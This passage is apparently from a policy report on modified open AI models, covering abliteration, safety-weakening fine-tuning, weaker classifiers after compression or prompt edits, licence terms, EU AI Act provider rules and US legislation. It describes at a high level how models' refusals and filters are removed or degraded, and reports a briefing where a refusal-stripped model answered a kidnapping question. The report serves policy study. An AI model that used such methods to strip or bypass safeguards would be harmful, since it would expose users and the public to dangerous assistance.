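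Weidmann also makes a political argument. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may discuss, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power. This supports letting people change a model's rules, but it doesn't require every public copy to answer every request, since a community could also publish models with different limits.

He also compares AI models to search engines, which criminals can use too. On this view, an altered model adds little risk if the same information is already easy to find. This may well be true of a general question about how a poison works, but it is less convincing for help that responds to a user's particular mistakes. Hunter worries more about chatbots that enthusiastically encourage someone planning violence, which search results don't do.

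The surveys and benchmarks here can't settle this argument, because they compare altered models with unaltered ones. A direct test would give some people an altered model, others the original, and others only a search engine, then compare how well they completed a harmless task that requires similar skills. The answer would also change over time. Another copy of an old altered model makes little difference when thousands already exist, but an altered version of a much more capable model might make a larger one.

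Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its own models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before release. The TamperBench results support the first claim, but the second is less reassuring because Google did not say whether it tests its models after removing their safeguards. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do before releasing them and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

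### Who controls an external guardrail

Casper and colleagues note that anyone who runs an open model can easily disable external filters. Someone who runs an altered model at home to avoid refusals can therefore turn off a safety classifier that was added to compensate for lost safety training.

The filter is much more useful when one person runs the model and another uses it. For example, a school that offers its pupils a chatbot controls the filter, and the pupils can't turn it off. The filter also helps a developer who has accidentally damaged a model's safety training. Abliteration.ai lets its customers set their own rules in a moderation layer. This can protect a customer's users from the model, but it does little to protect the public from a malicious customer. SC Media reports that the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

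Even a good filter doesn't fully make up for weakened safety training. Suppose a charity's chatbot gave harmful answers to 7% of harmful requests, and fine-tuning raised this to 40%, roughly as in Hsiung and colleagues' experiment. With a classifier that misses 10% of harmful answers from either version, users would receive harmful answers to 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 4% afterwards. That is nearly six times as many, so the charity should test the model both with and without the filter.

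As with image models, the sites that host altered chat models can limit their distribution. Because 20 accounts supplied most of the downloads in Sokhansanj's survey, Hugging Face could reduce access considerably by acting against a few of them, at least until other people uploaded the same files. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many other altered models online. GitHub told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows source code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

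Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, as Stability AI does with unsafe images, so that an altered copy has less to reveal. Casper and colleagues find this promising for whole areas of science, such as weapons-related biology. Filtering works less well for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt to apply it to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. One filtering method added less than 1% to the cost of training but also removed many harmless documents. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without the dangerous knowledge might fail to recognise malicious use.

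## Licences: which conditions reach modified copies

People can legally publish modified guardrails when a licence allows it. A licence is the copyright holder's permission to use, change and share a work, usually with conditions. Without one, copyright law generally lets only the owner copy or change the work.

A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and certain notices. Other licences add behavioural-use clauses, which forbid named uses such as harassment or warfare and usually oblige anyone who shares a copy to pass the ban on. Neither kind requires a modified guardrail to work as well as the original. (Legal duties that apply whatever the licence, such as those in the European Union, are a separate matter.)

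### Four licences compared

OpenAI, Meta and Google each chose a different licence for their open safety classifiers. Stable Diffusion came with a fourth licence, a version of the Open and Responsible AI License (OpenRAIL). The table shows what each licence requires of someone who changes the model and passes it on.

| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 licence | Gemma terms | OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
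| Applies to | gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Include the licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark changed files | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pass on forbidden uses | Has none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep safeguards | No | Bans deliberate removal | Bans attempts to get around safety filters | No |
| Re-test after changes | No | No | No | No |

Three of the licences require a prominent notice on any changed file, but the notice only has to state that somebody changed it, without identifying the person or describing the change. A file of weights contains little but numbers, so the notice usually goes in the documentation.

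The Meta licence printed in full in *Llama Guard 4 12B* has no such rule. It requires anyone who distributes a model trained or fine-tuned using Llama to begin that model's name with "Llama". The name shows where the model came from, but not what has changed. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* has the same naming rule.

The Gemma terms and OpenRAIL require anyone who shares a copy to bind the next recipient to the restrictions on use. Meta gets a similar result by requiring people to include its agreement, which incorporates a separate use policy. Apache 2.0 has no forbidden uses to pass on. It is also irrevocable for users who follow its terms, which supports ROOST's view that nobody can withdraw gpt-oss-safeguard. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and they must then delete the model.

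Meta's and Google's use policies come closest to protecting safety itself. Meta forbids people to intentionally remove safety measures, which seems to cover abliterated copies of its recent chat models. But a charity that accidentally doubles a classifier's miss rate by fine-tuning it breaks neither company's rule. OpenRAIL doesn't mention Stable Diffusion's image filter, so whether someone who leaves it out breaks the licence depends on what they do with the images. Under OpenRAIL, users should also make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. This could help corrections reach old copies, but it is hard to apply to copies that someone has already modified.

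None of the four requires a new safety test. All disclaim any warranty and make users responsible for deciding whether the model suits their purpose. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids people to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI system. Somebody who tests a compressed classifier and finds that it misses most German threats would therefore have to tell end users. This creates a slight incentive not to test, because people don't have to disclose dangers they don't know about.

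Under the same policy, people who live in the European Union and companies based there don't get the licence's main rights to multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text. This exclusion doesn't apply to people who only use a finished product containing such a model. It seems to cover Llama Guard 4, which is multimodal and comes with the Llama 4 licence. If so, a German company can't legally retrain Llama Guard 4 to correct its weakness in languages other than English, but could still retrain the older, text-only Llama Guard 3-8B.

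### One classifier, two modifications

Suppose a youth charity in Canada fine-tunes Llama Guard 4 on its own messages and publishes the result as Llama-YouthGuard. The miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, but nobody measures the change. A volunteer then quantizes Llama-YouthGuard to run on cheaper computers and publishes the smaller version, which has a miss rate of 30%.

| Duty under the Llama 4 licence | Charity | Volunteer |
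|---|---|---|
| Supply Meta's agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Display "Built with Llama" | Yes | Yes |
| Begin the model's name with "Llama" | Yes | Probably |
| Include Meta's copyright notice in a "Notice" file | Yes | Yes |
| Follow Meta's use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Describe the changes | No | No |
| Measure the miss rate | No | No |

(The volunteer's naming duty is only probable because the clause covers people who "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" a model, and compression may not count.)

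The charity and the volunteer can meet every licence condition even if the miss rate triples. A school that downloads the smaller version will know that it is based on Llama, but may not know that two parties have changed it since Meta tested it.

If the charity had started from gpt-oss-safeguard, both would have to supply the Apache text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The school would then at least learn that the files were not OpenAI's originals. Apache 2.0 also lets people add terms to a modified version, so successive versions of a model can gain restrictions as well as lose them. The charity could, for example, forbid employers to use its classifier to monitor staff.

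Each new publisher of a model can add its own terms. NVIDIA's page for trying Llama Guard 4 online, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, lists NVIDIA's terms of service, NVIDIA's model licence and Meta's licence, along with the words "Built with Llama".

If the volunteer labels the smaller version "MIT" instead, the label is wrong, because people can't pass on rights they don't have. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* makes this point about Llama-based models that carry an Apache licence. But the school sees only the label, so it has no obvious reason to look for Meta's use policy.

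### How often the terms change or disappear

Wrong labels of this kind seem to be common. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of models on Hugging Face had a different licence from their parent. They ranked the 20 most common licences by the usual direction of change, and 84% of the changes ran down the list. The Gemma terms were at the top, followed by two of the Llama licences. When a descendant of a model under the Gemma terms had a new licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain none of Google's bans.

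The 15% includes changes that may break no condition, such as a switch from MIT to Apache 2.0, so it is not a rate of violations. Relabelling a Gemma model as MIT, though, probably breaks Google's terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

Documentation gets lost in the same process. About 30% of the derived models had documentation with phrases like "automatically generated", mostly because fine-tuning software had written it. Such software can record the training settings, but it can't report whether a classifier still catches threats unless somebody has tested that. The shorter documentation also matters for licences, because it is often the only place for a notice of changes.

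In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licences of AI models with those of finished applications that use them. They searched GitHub for Python code that loads any of 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face, and found 362,424 pairs of models and code repositories whose licences they could compare. In 128,568 of these pairs (35.5%), the repository's licence conflicted with the model's. About 85% of the conflicts paired an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL, with a permissive one. Only 0.4% of repositories kept the AI-specific terms.

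However, the 35.5% depends on a debatable rule. Many applications download a model from Hugging Face when they run, so their repositories contain the developer's code but not the model. Putting an Apache licence on that code doesn't necessarily relicense the model. Jewitt and colleagues count a conflict anyway, because they interpret AI-specific licences as requiring applications to include the model's terms. Only 3.2% of the same links conflict under the European Commission's compatibility rules for ordinary software, which don't cover AI-specific terms. The share of applications that break a licence probably lies between the two figures.

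Their software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts, so most would be easy to correct by changing the licence. This would restore the list of forbidden uses but would not change the model's behaviour.

Permissive licences have conditions too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether 4,077 models and 16,408 GitHub applications under MIT, Apache 2.0 or the similar BSD licence met them. They counted a model or application as fully compliant if its files included the complete licence text and a copyright notice.

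| | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The contrast results partly from how the researchers chose their sample. They identified a model's licence from the label on its Hugging Face page, but an application's licence from its files. This excluded applications with no licence information in their files, so the rest were bound to do well. Earlier research, which they cite, found no licence file in 34% of GitHub repositories. Models do far worse even by this fairer comparison, since 93.4% of those in the full study had no licence file.

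The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the design of the two sites. GitHub users expect a project to include a licence file, whereas Hugging Face users usually name the licence in a field at the top of the documentation. Size and legal resources don't seem to help much. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 leading organisations on Hugging Face met both conditions.

A company can't break its own licence by leaving out the text, so these gaps mainly cause trouble for the people who copy its models. They can find the Apache text online and add it, but a missing copyright notice is harder to replace because they may not know who owns the rights. Applications often drop the notice even when the model includes one. In 2,104 links from fully compliant models to applications, the application kept the model's notice in only 121 (5.75%). As in the 2025 audit, some of these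 applications may not contain a copy of the model.

In May 2026 RedMonk, a firm of technology analysts, scanned about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 70% had no licence label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the open-source definition, has approved the licences of more than two-thirds of the rest. A missing licence doesn't grant permission, so a cautious developer would avoid modifying a model without one, even if its publisher probably meant to share it freely.

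### Counting copies and counting downloads

Models without a licence matter less in practice than one would expect from the 70% figure, because many of them get few downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with no documented licence received 31.2% of downloads in 2025.

In the same study, models with use policies fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025, while those with licences that allow any use went from 54.1% in 2023 to 55.1% in 2025. One of the study's captions seems to contradict the drift towards permissive licences by describing licences with use policies as replacing those that allow any use. If a large shift of that kind happened at all, it must have been by 2023, after Stable Diffusion and Llama 2 had made use policies common.

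Laufer and colleagues' findings are compatible with a real shift in downloads, but the share of modified copies without a use policy can differ widely from the share of downloads without one. Suppose a company releases a model with a use policy and people download it a million times. Other developers publish 100 modified copies, relabel 15 of them as Apache 2.0, and each copy gets 1,000 downloads. Then 15% of the modified copies have lost the use policy, but they account for only 15,000 of the 1.1 million total downloads, or 1.4%.

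Tracing which models derive from which is the better way to measure what happens to licence conditions when people modify a model, but download counts are better for estimating how many people receive a model without its original terms.

*Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted about 45,000 repositories across Hugging Face with OpenRAIL-type or Llama 2 licences in January 2024, roughly a quarter of those with any licence. A 2025 paper by much the same team, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found licences with behavioural-use clauses on 12.1% of models, apparently meaning 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 that had a licence. That would be about 79,000 models, so the number would have grown while the share halved. The 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues classified licences differently and put the share at 19%, which would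 still be a fall.

### The case for forbidding uses

The 2024 paper by McDuff and colleagues gives the fullest argument for behavioural-use clauses. Researchers without a legal team often have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it. A ready-made licence with use restrictions gives them another option. One of the four developers interviewed for the paper said licensing was "not our expertise".

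They also argue that licences can fill gaps in the law. Legislation takes years, while new models appear every month, and a general law can't easily account for one model's weaknesses. A translation system that makes many mistakes may be fine for holiday chat but dangerous for medical documents. Its developer knows this and can use the licence to forbid medical use from the day of release.

If someone breaks the terms, the licensor can seek a court order to stop them and claim damages. McDuff and colleagues argue that the clauses discourage misuse even without lawsuits, because companies employ lawyers to make sure they comply. This is plausible for large companies but much less plausible for an anonymous person who publishes abliterated models. The paper does not measure any deterrent effect, and several of its authors belong to Responsible AI Licenses, an initiative that develops these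 licences.

The argument is also stronger for models that generate content than for most guardrails. A chat model could write propaganda or plan a fraud. A safety classifier has fewer harmful uses, although a government could use one to censor its critics. For most classifiers, a ban on harmful uses prevents little harm, and a badly worded ban can hinder safety work.

### Unclear wording and the open-source definition

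The 2025 paper compares 25 behavioural-use clauses across popular licences and finds that publishers often word similar bans differently. An OpenRAIL licence forbids using a model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's policy for Llama 2 and 3 forbids promoting or facilitating harassment, abuse, threats or bullying. A harsh but honest restaurant review could count as disparagement under the OpenRAIL licence but would hardly count as harassment under Meta's policy. A developer who combines models under both licences has to satisfy both.

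A clause can also forbid work that its author would probably welcome. McDuff and colleagues' online licence generator has ten mandatory clauses, one of which forbids use "for purposes of administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration, or asylum processes". Its example is predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Read literally, the clause might also forbid the guardrails that Mozilla.ai tested for chatbots that answer asylum seekers' questions. It could also make a moderation team hesitate to report illegal images to the police, which is the problem ROOST wants to avoid.

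McDuff and colleagues want standard wording that developers can customise by choosing from a fixed list. This would make licences easier to compare, but the asylum example shows that a standard clause can spread a badly drafted rule to every model licensed under it.

Supporters of open-source software object to use restrictions in principle, however clear the wording. The movement's first freedom is to run a program for any purpose, and a behavioural-use clause removes it. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* accepts that this conflict exists and argues only that developers should have the option of including such clauses. Some publishers have dropped use restrictions from later models. DeepSeek put them on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

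Both permissive and restrictive licences have drawbacks for someone who adapts a guardrail. A permissive licence would let the school in the earlier example retrain its classifier for any purpose, but it would also let others retrain it for censorship. Under a restrictive licence, the school might need a lawyer to find out whether its plans are allowed.

### Who can enforce a licence against a modified copy

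Courts have enforced the conditions of ordinary open-source licences. The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues cites an American case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, and a 2024 French appeal judgment that ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages to the software company Entr'Ouvert. Both cases concerned conditions on copying and sharing software, such as keeping notices. Behavioural-use clauses, which ban harmful uses, had not been "tested in court" as of May 2025, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*.

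Modified copies often reach people who never dealt with the original publisher. This is a legal problem because copyright binds everyone, but a contract generally binds only those who agree to it. It is uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights, since training produces them automatically. If it doesn't, Meta would have to rely on its contract. Under the terms of Meta's licence, anyone who uses any part of the model agrees to them, but a court might not hold the school to an agreement that the volunteer never passed on. Jewitt and colleagues also cite Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally fragile.

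The publisher also has to discover the violation. Existing software can scan public code for a licensed model but can't easily detect what people use the model for. A company that runs a modified model on its own computers may leave no public trace. Many of the 308 licences that McDuff and colleagues collected from their tool came from small developers, who are unlikely to have the money to investigate.

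The 2025 paper therefore calls for new ways to track compliance:

- Fingerprinting hides a recognisable response in a model, so that its developer can later identify a copy.
- Watermarking adds a statistical pattern to a model's output, which links a piece of text or an image to the model that produced it.
- A public forum would let people report suspected violations.

Watermarking and fingerprinting suit chat and image models better than classifiers. Llama Guard's verdicts are too short to carry a watermark. A fingerprint might work if the developer could send messages to the suspected copy, but a school's classifier normally runs behind other software, where outsiders can't send it messages. Even a perfect fingerprint would show only where a copy came from, not whether somebody had used it for a forbidden purpose or whether it still caught threats.

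The paper also predicts that some developers will give up on tracking and build restrictions into the model so that it performs badly at forbidden tasks. The TamperBench results suggest that a determined person could undo these restrictions too.

Hosting sites can act without going to court or proving a breach of the original developer's licence. Their own rules can cover every model they host, including copies whose licence labels are wrong or missing.

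A licence could in principle require anyone who publishes a modified guardrail to report its results on a named test. This would address lost protection directly, which a ban on harmful uses does not. Many people would probably ignore the condition, since so few include even a text file they could copy in seconds. It might work better for Hugging Face to add a field for safety test results beside the existing licence field. An empty field would at least show the school that nobody had reported testing the copy.

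## European Union rules on who answers for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on AI developers on top of any licence conditions, but exempts some free and open-source work. It places most duties on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model or AI system and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Someone who modifies another developer's work can become a provider, but only by making a very large change or working on certain sensitive uses. A charity that fine-tunes a small chat model and doubles its rate of harmful answers will not normally become the model's provider.

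The Act has separate rules for models and for systems, the finished products that contain them. Safety training is part of a model, whereas a separate filter usually belongs to the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that gaps in the definitions of the two make it unclear who has a provider's duties when a product combines several components. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, the Act generally doesn't apply to systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exceptions include high-risk and banned systems.

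### What providers of general-purpose models must do

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks competently and fit into many different products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of its provider:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
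- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the data summary.

These exemptions do not cover models with "systemic risk", the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning probably counts towards that figure, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Providers of these models must test them, including with adversarial prompts, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act requires providers of smaller general-purpose models to record any testing they do, but does not require comparable safety testing.

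### The one-third test

The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model. In the European Commission's view, set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than one third of the computing used to train the original model.

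Some modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took. They use a fixed threshold instead.

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Training computing known or possible to estimate | One third of that amount |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Unknown, without systemic risk | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

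A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

The test applies only to people or companies other than the original provider. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), notes that further training by the original provider never creates a new model. Meta therefore remains responsible for a Llama model it fine-tunes itself, while an outside developer who does the same fine-tuning usually doesn't become a provider.

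The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively interpret the AI Act. The guidelines also cover only that Act, so a modifier may still be liable under other laws. In May 2026 the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the version of 18 July 2025, and no later revision is known.

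### A change four million times too small

For ordinary language models, the European Commission accepts this estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a charity then fine-tunes all the model's weights on 2,000 examples of 200 tokens each. Three passes through the examples come to 1.2 million tokens. Hossain and colleagues used the same number of examples and passes to fine-tune safety classifiers.

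| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁶) | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The threshold is about four million times larger than the charity's change. The charity would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. If nobody knew how the original was trained, a lower fixed threshold would apply, but even that would be almost 600,000 times larger than the change. The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30%, which makes no difference here.

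Yet fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless examples can considerably weaken a chat model's refusals, as the experiments on redistributed models showed. Someone can also compress a finished model, leave out its filter or shorten its policy prompt without any training. The one-third test therefore misses nearly all the known ways a copied guardrail can lose protection.

### Why the Commission counts computing

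The European Commission wanted a simple test because many people modify models and each has to work out whether the rules apply. The test uses the amount of computing, which combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission expects a change above the threshold to alter the model enough that regulators and other companies need new information. A change that large also probably involves a lot of new data, which may raise copyright questions.

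The threshold is relative so that it treats large and small models alike. Training an 80-billion-parameter model on a given text takes ten times as much computing as training an 8-billion-parameter one, so a fixed limit would apply more often to people who modify large models. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently cross the threshold, but it expects more to do so in future and may change its approach.

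These are sensible reasons for a rule about documentation and copyright, but they don't make the amount of computing a good measure of safety. A relative threshold also lets modifiers train on more data when the original developer used more. The Commission's examples include a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens and one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion. A modifier could train the larger model on up to 4 trillion tokens and the smaller one on up to 12 trillion without crossing the threshold, although nothing suggests that the smaller model's safeguards are three times as hard to damage.

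The Commission also doesn't explain how to add up successive modifications by different people. If five people in turn each use a quarter of the computing that went into the original model, none of them crosses the threshold, although together they have used more than the original developer.

The Commission could in principle look beyond the computing threshold, since it calls the threshold indicative and promises to assess individual cases. It might decide that someone who removes the refusals from a very advanced model has significantly changed its systemic risk. This would be harder to argue for the 8-billion-parameter model, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced models, and removing refusals does not change a model's generality or, in the usual sense, its capabilities.

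For advanced models, some responsibility probably stays with the original provider. The Commission argues that this provider can't reasonably foresee how a change above the threshold will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of refusals with little compute, and allow for them in its own risk assessment, although nobody has an equivalent duty for small models.

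*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses placing more duties on original developers, such as preventing fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards, or withdrawing access from customers who do it. A company could do this if it offers fine-tuning through its own online service, but not if it has published the model's weights.

Licences could fill part of the gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that developers of commercial models state in the licence that anyone who releases a modified version under their own name becomes its provider. It warns that an open model could lose its exemptions if its licence adds terms of this kind. The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions in an open-source licence, but not terms that limit use to research or charge a fee above a certain number of users. It might accept a condition that modifiers publish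 safety test results, though a cautious developer would want the Commission to confirm this first.

The Commission could measure the change more directly by requiring anyone who publishes a modified model commercially to run a short, free test of refusals and report the result beside the original model's. This would take more effort than estimating the computing used, but perhaps only a few hours for a small model. The Commission says it is still looking for other criteria that small developers could use easily.

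### Whether a safety classifier is a general-purpose model

The European Commission's guidelines don't mention safety classifiers. Their indicator for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. The 8-billion-parameter model above was trained with about seven times that many operations, and a classifier made from it would inherit that training.

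However, the Commission does not count a model as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently. For example, it excludes a model for transcribing speech, even though the model generates text and took 10²⁴ operations to train. Deciding whether a message is safe seems about as narrow as transcription. By this reasoning, some of the guardrails discussed so far would probably count as general-purpose and others would not.

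| Guardrail | General-purpose model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's teen policies | No | They are text, not a model |
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | No | It scores images and generates nothing |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | Almost certainly not | It can print only 20 different tokens |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | Probably not | It can generate text, but Meta trained it for one task |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Unclear | It reasons in ordinary language and applies any written policy |

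Under another of the Commission's rules, anything the original provider does to a model after its main training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. This complicates the answer for Llama Guard, because Meta made it from its own Llama models, and a lawyer could argue that the classifier is legally a later stage of Llama. The Commission probably wrote this rule with successive versions of a chat model in mind, and it hasn't addressed classifiers made from one.

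Whether a classifier counts as a general-purpose model would matter little to most people who retrain one. These duties apply only to general-purpose models, and only to modifiers who cross the one-third threshold. For an open model without systemic risk, those modifiers would owe little more than a copyright policy and a data summary, neither of which would reveal a higher miss rate.

### Article 25 and high-risk systems

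The Act is stricter about systems used for sensitive purposes. Examples of "high-risk" uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. A homework chatbot or a forum's moderation filter would not usually count as high-risk.

Article 25 makes someone other than the original provider responsible for a high-risk system if they do any of the following:

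- put their own name or trademark on it
- modify it substantially
- change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* summary, the original provider then no longer has a provider's obligations but must cooperate and supply the necessary information.

A change to a high-risk system is likely to be a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or purpose and wasn't anticipated in the conformity assessment, the check the system must pass before it goes on the market. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) was written for CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft. One of its examples is a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants, then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is probably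 a substantial modification.

He finds smaller changes harder to classify. The retailer might only lower the cut-off score for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Changes to a guardrail's blocking threshold are hard to classify for the same reason. Suppose a recruitment system includes a classifier that stops it from using applicants' medical information, and an employer replaces this classifier with a compressed copy that misses twice as much. If the vendor's assessment covered only the original, the employer has probably made a substantial modification. It is unclear whether the same is true if the employer doubles the misses by adjusting the threshold in the vendor's settings.

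Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into another that monitors patients for signs that they are getting worse. An approved update to the scores can make the second system less reliable, even though nobody has changed it. A filter placed after a chat model could fail in the same way when somebody updates the model. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

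*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that some companies will adapt a system through its prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that they can argue the change isn't substantial. Changing prompts could have the same effect as fine-tuning, since Hu found that even a small edit to a classifier's instruction can greatly raise its miss rate. But Article 25, unlike the one-third test, does not depend on how much computing a change uses, so a regulator could reject the company's argument by pointing to the effects of the change.

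Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to help the system's provider comply. Article 25 exempts people who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page says the Act encourages these developers to publish documentation such as model cards. A vendor that builds a free classifier into a recruitment system therefore has no right under Article 25 to the publisher's help, but it must still show that the whole system complies, so it has a strong reason to test the exact copy it uses.

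### Dates, powers and a new ban

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The timetable below includes the new dates, as given in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that make sexual images of children, or intimate images of identifiable people without consent |
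| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI safety components in regulated products |

A high-risk system already in use when the Act's rules for such systems start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer who modifies an old recruitment system could therefore bring it under the Act.

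The ban comes closest to requiring a guardrail, because it also covers putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. A company that offered an unfiltered public image generator based on Stable Diffusion could break this rule even if the model's licence allowed it to leave the filter out. It is less clear whether a bare file of weights counts as a system, or how many unwanted images a filter may miss and still be reasonable.

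Since August 2026, the Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order changes or a recall. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules under which the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years.

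The Commission's powers are of little use against most altered copies. An uploader whose changes fall below the one-third threshold isn't a provider, and a hobbyist who publishes a model outside any commercial activity may not be placing it on the market. Hugging Face isn't the provider of a model merely because it hosts the files. The Commission could order the original developer to recall a model, but existing copies would remain in use.

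### Congress and the states

The United States has no federal equivalent of the one-third test. In late April 2026, WXXI News reported, members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of models with their refusals removed, hosted by the counterterrorism centre NCITE. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, a Romanian report based on Politico's, describes a closed-door briefing that NCITE held with the House Homeland Security Committee, where members could question the models themselves. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked how someone might kidnap a member of Congress and got a detailed answer in under three seconds. The demonstration did not show whether the models' answers would have worked.

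Later bills have focused on the companies that build the most powerful models. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) covers a proposal for audits and transparency reports. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes another that would make leading companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. Such a switch would do little about models people have already downloaded.

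The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, deals with modification more directly. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain powerful models before release, and again before deploying them after "substantial modifications". The agency would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. It is unclear whether the duty would apply to someone who modifies another developer's open model. Another of Gottheimer's bills would keep Chinese open-weight models, and software that relies on them, off government devices. None of these bills is known to have become law.

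California and New York have their own laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones. Both laws use a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the computing used to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the example, so they are unlikely to affect anyone who fine-tunes a model of that size. It is less clear whether someone who makes a small change to a model above the threshold would count as its developer.
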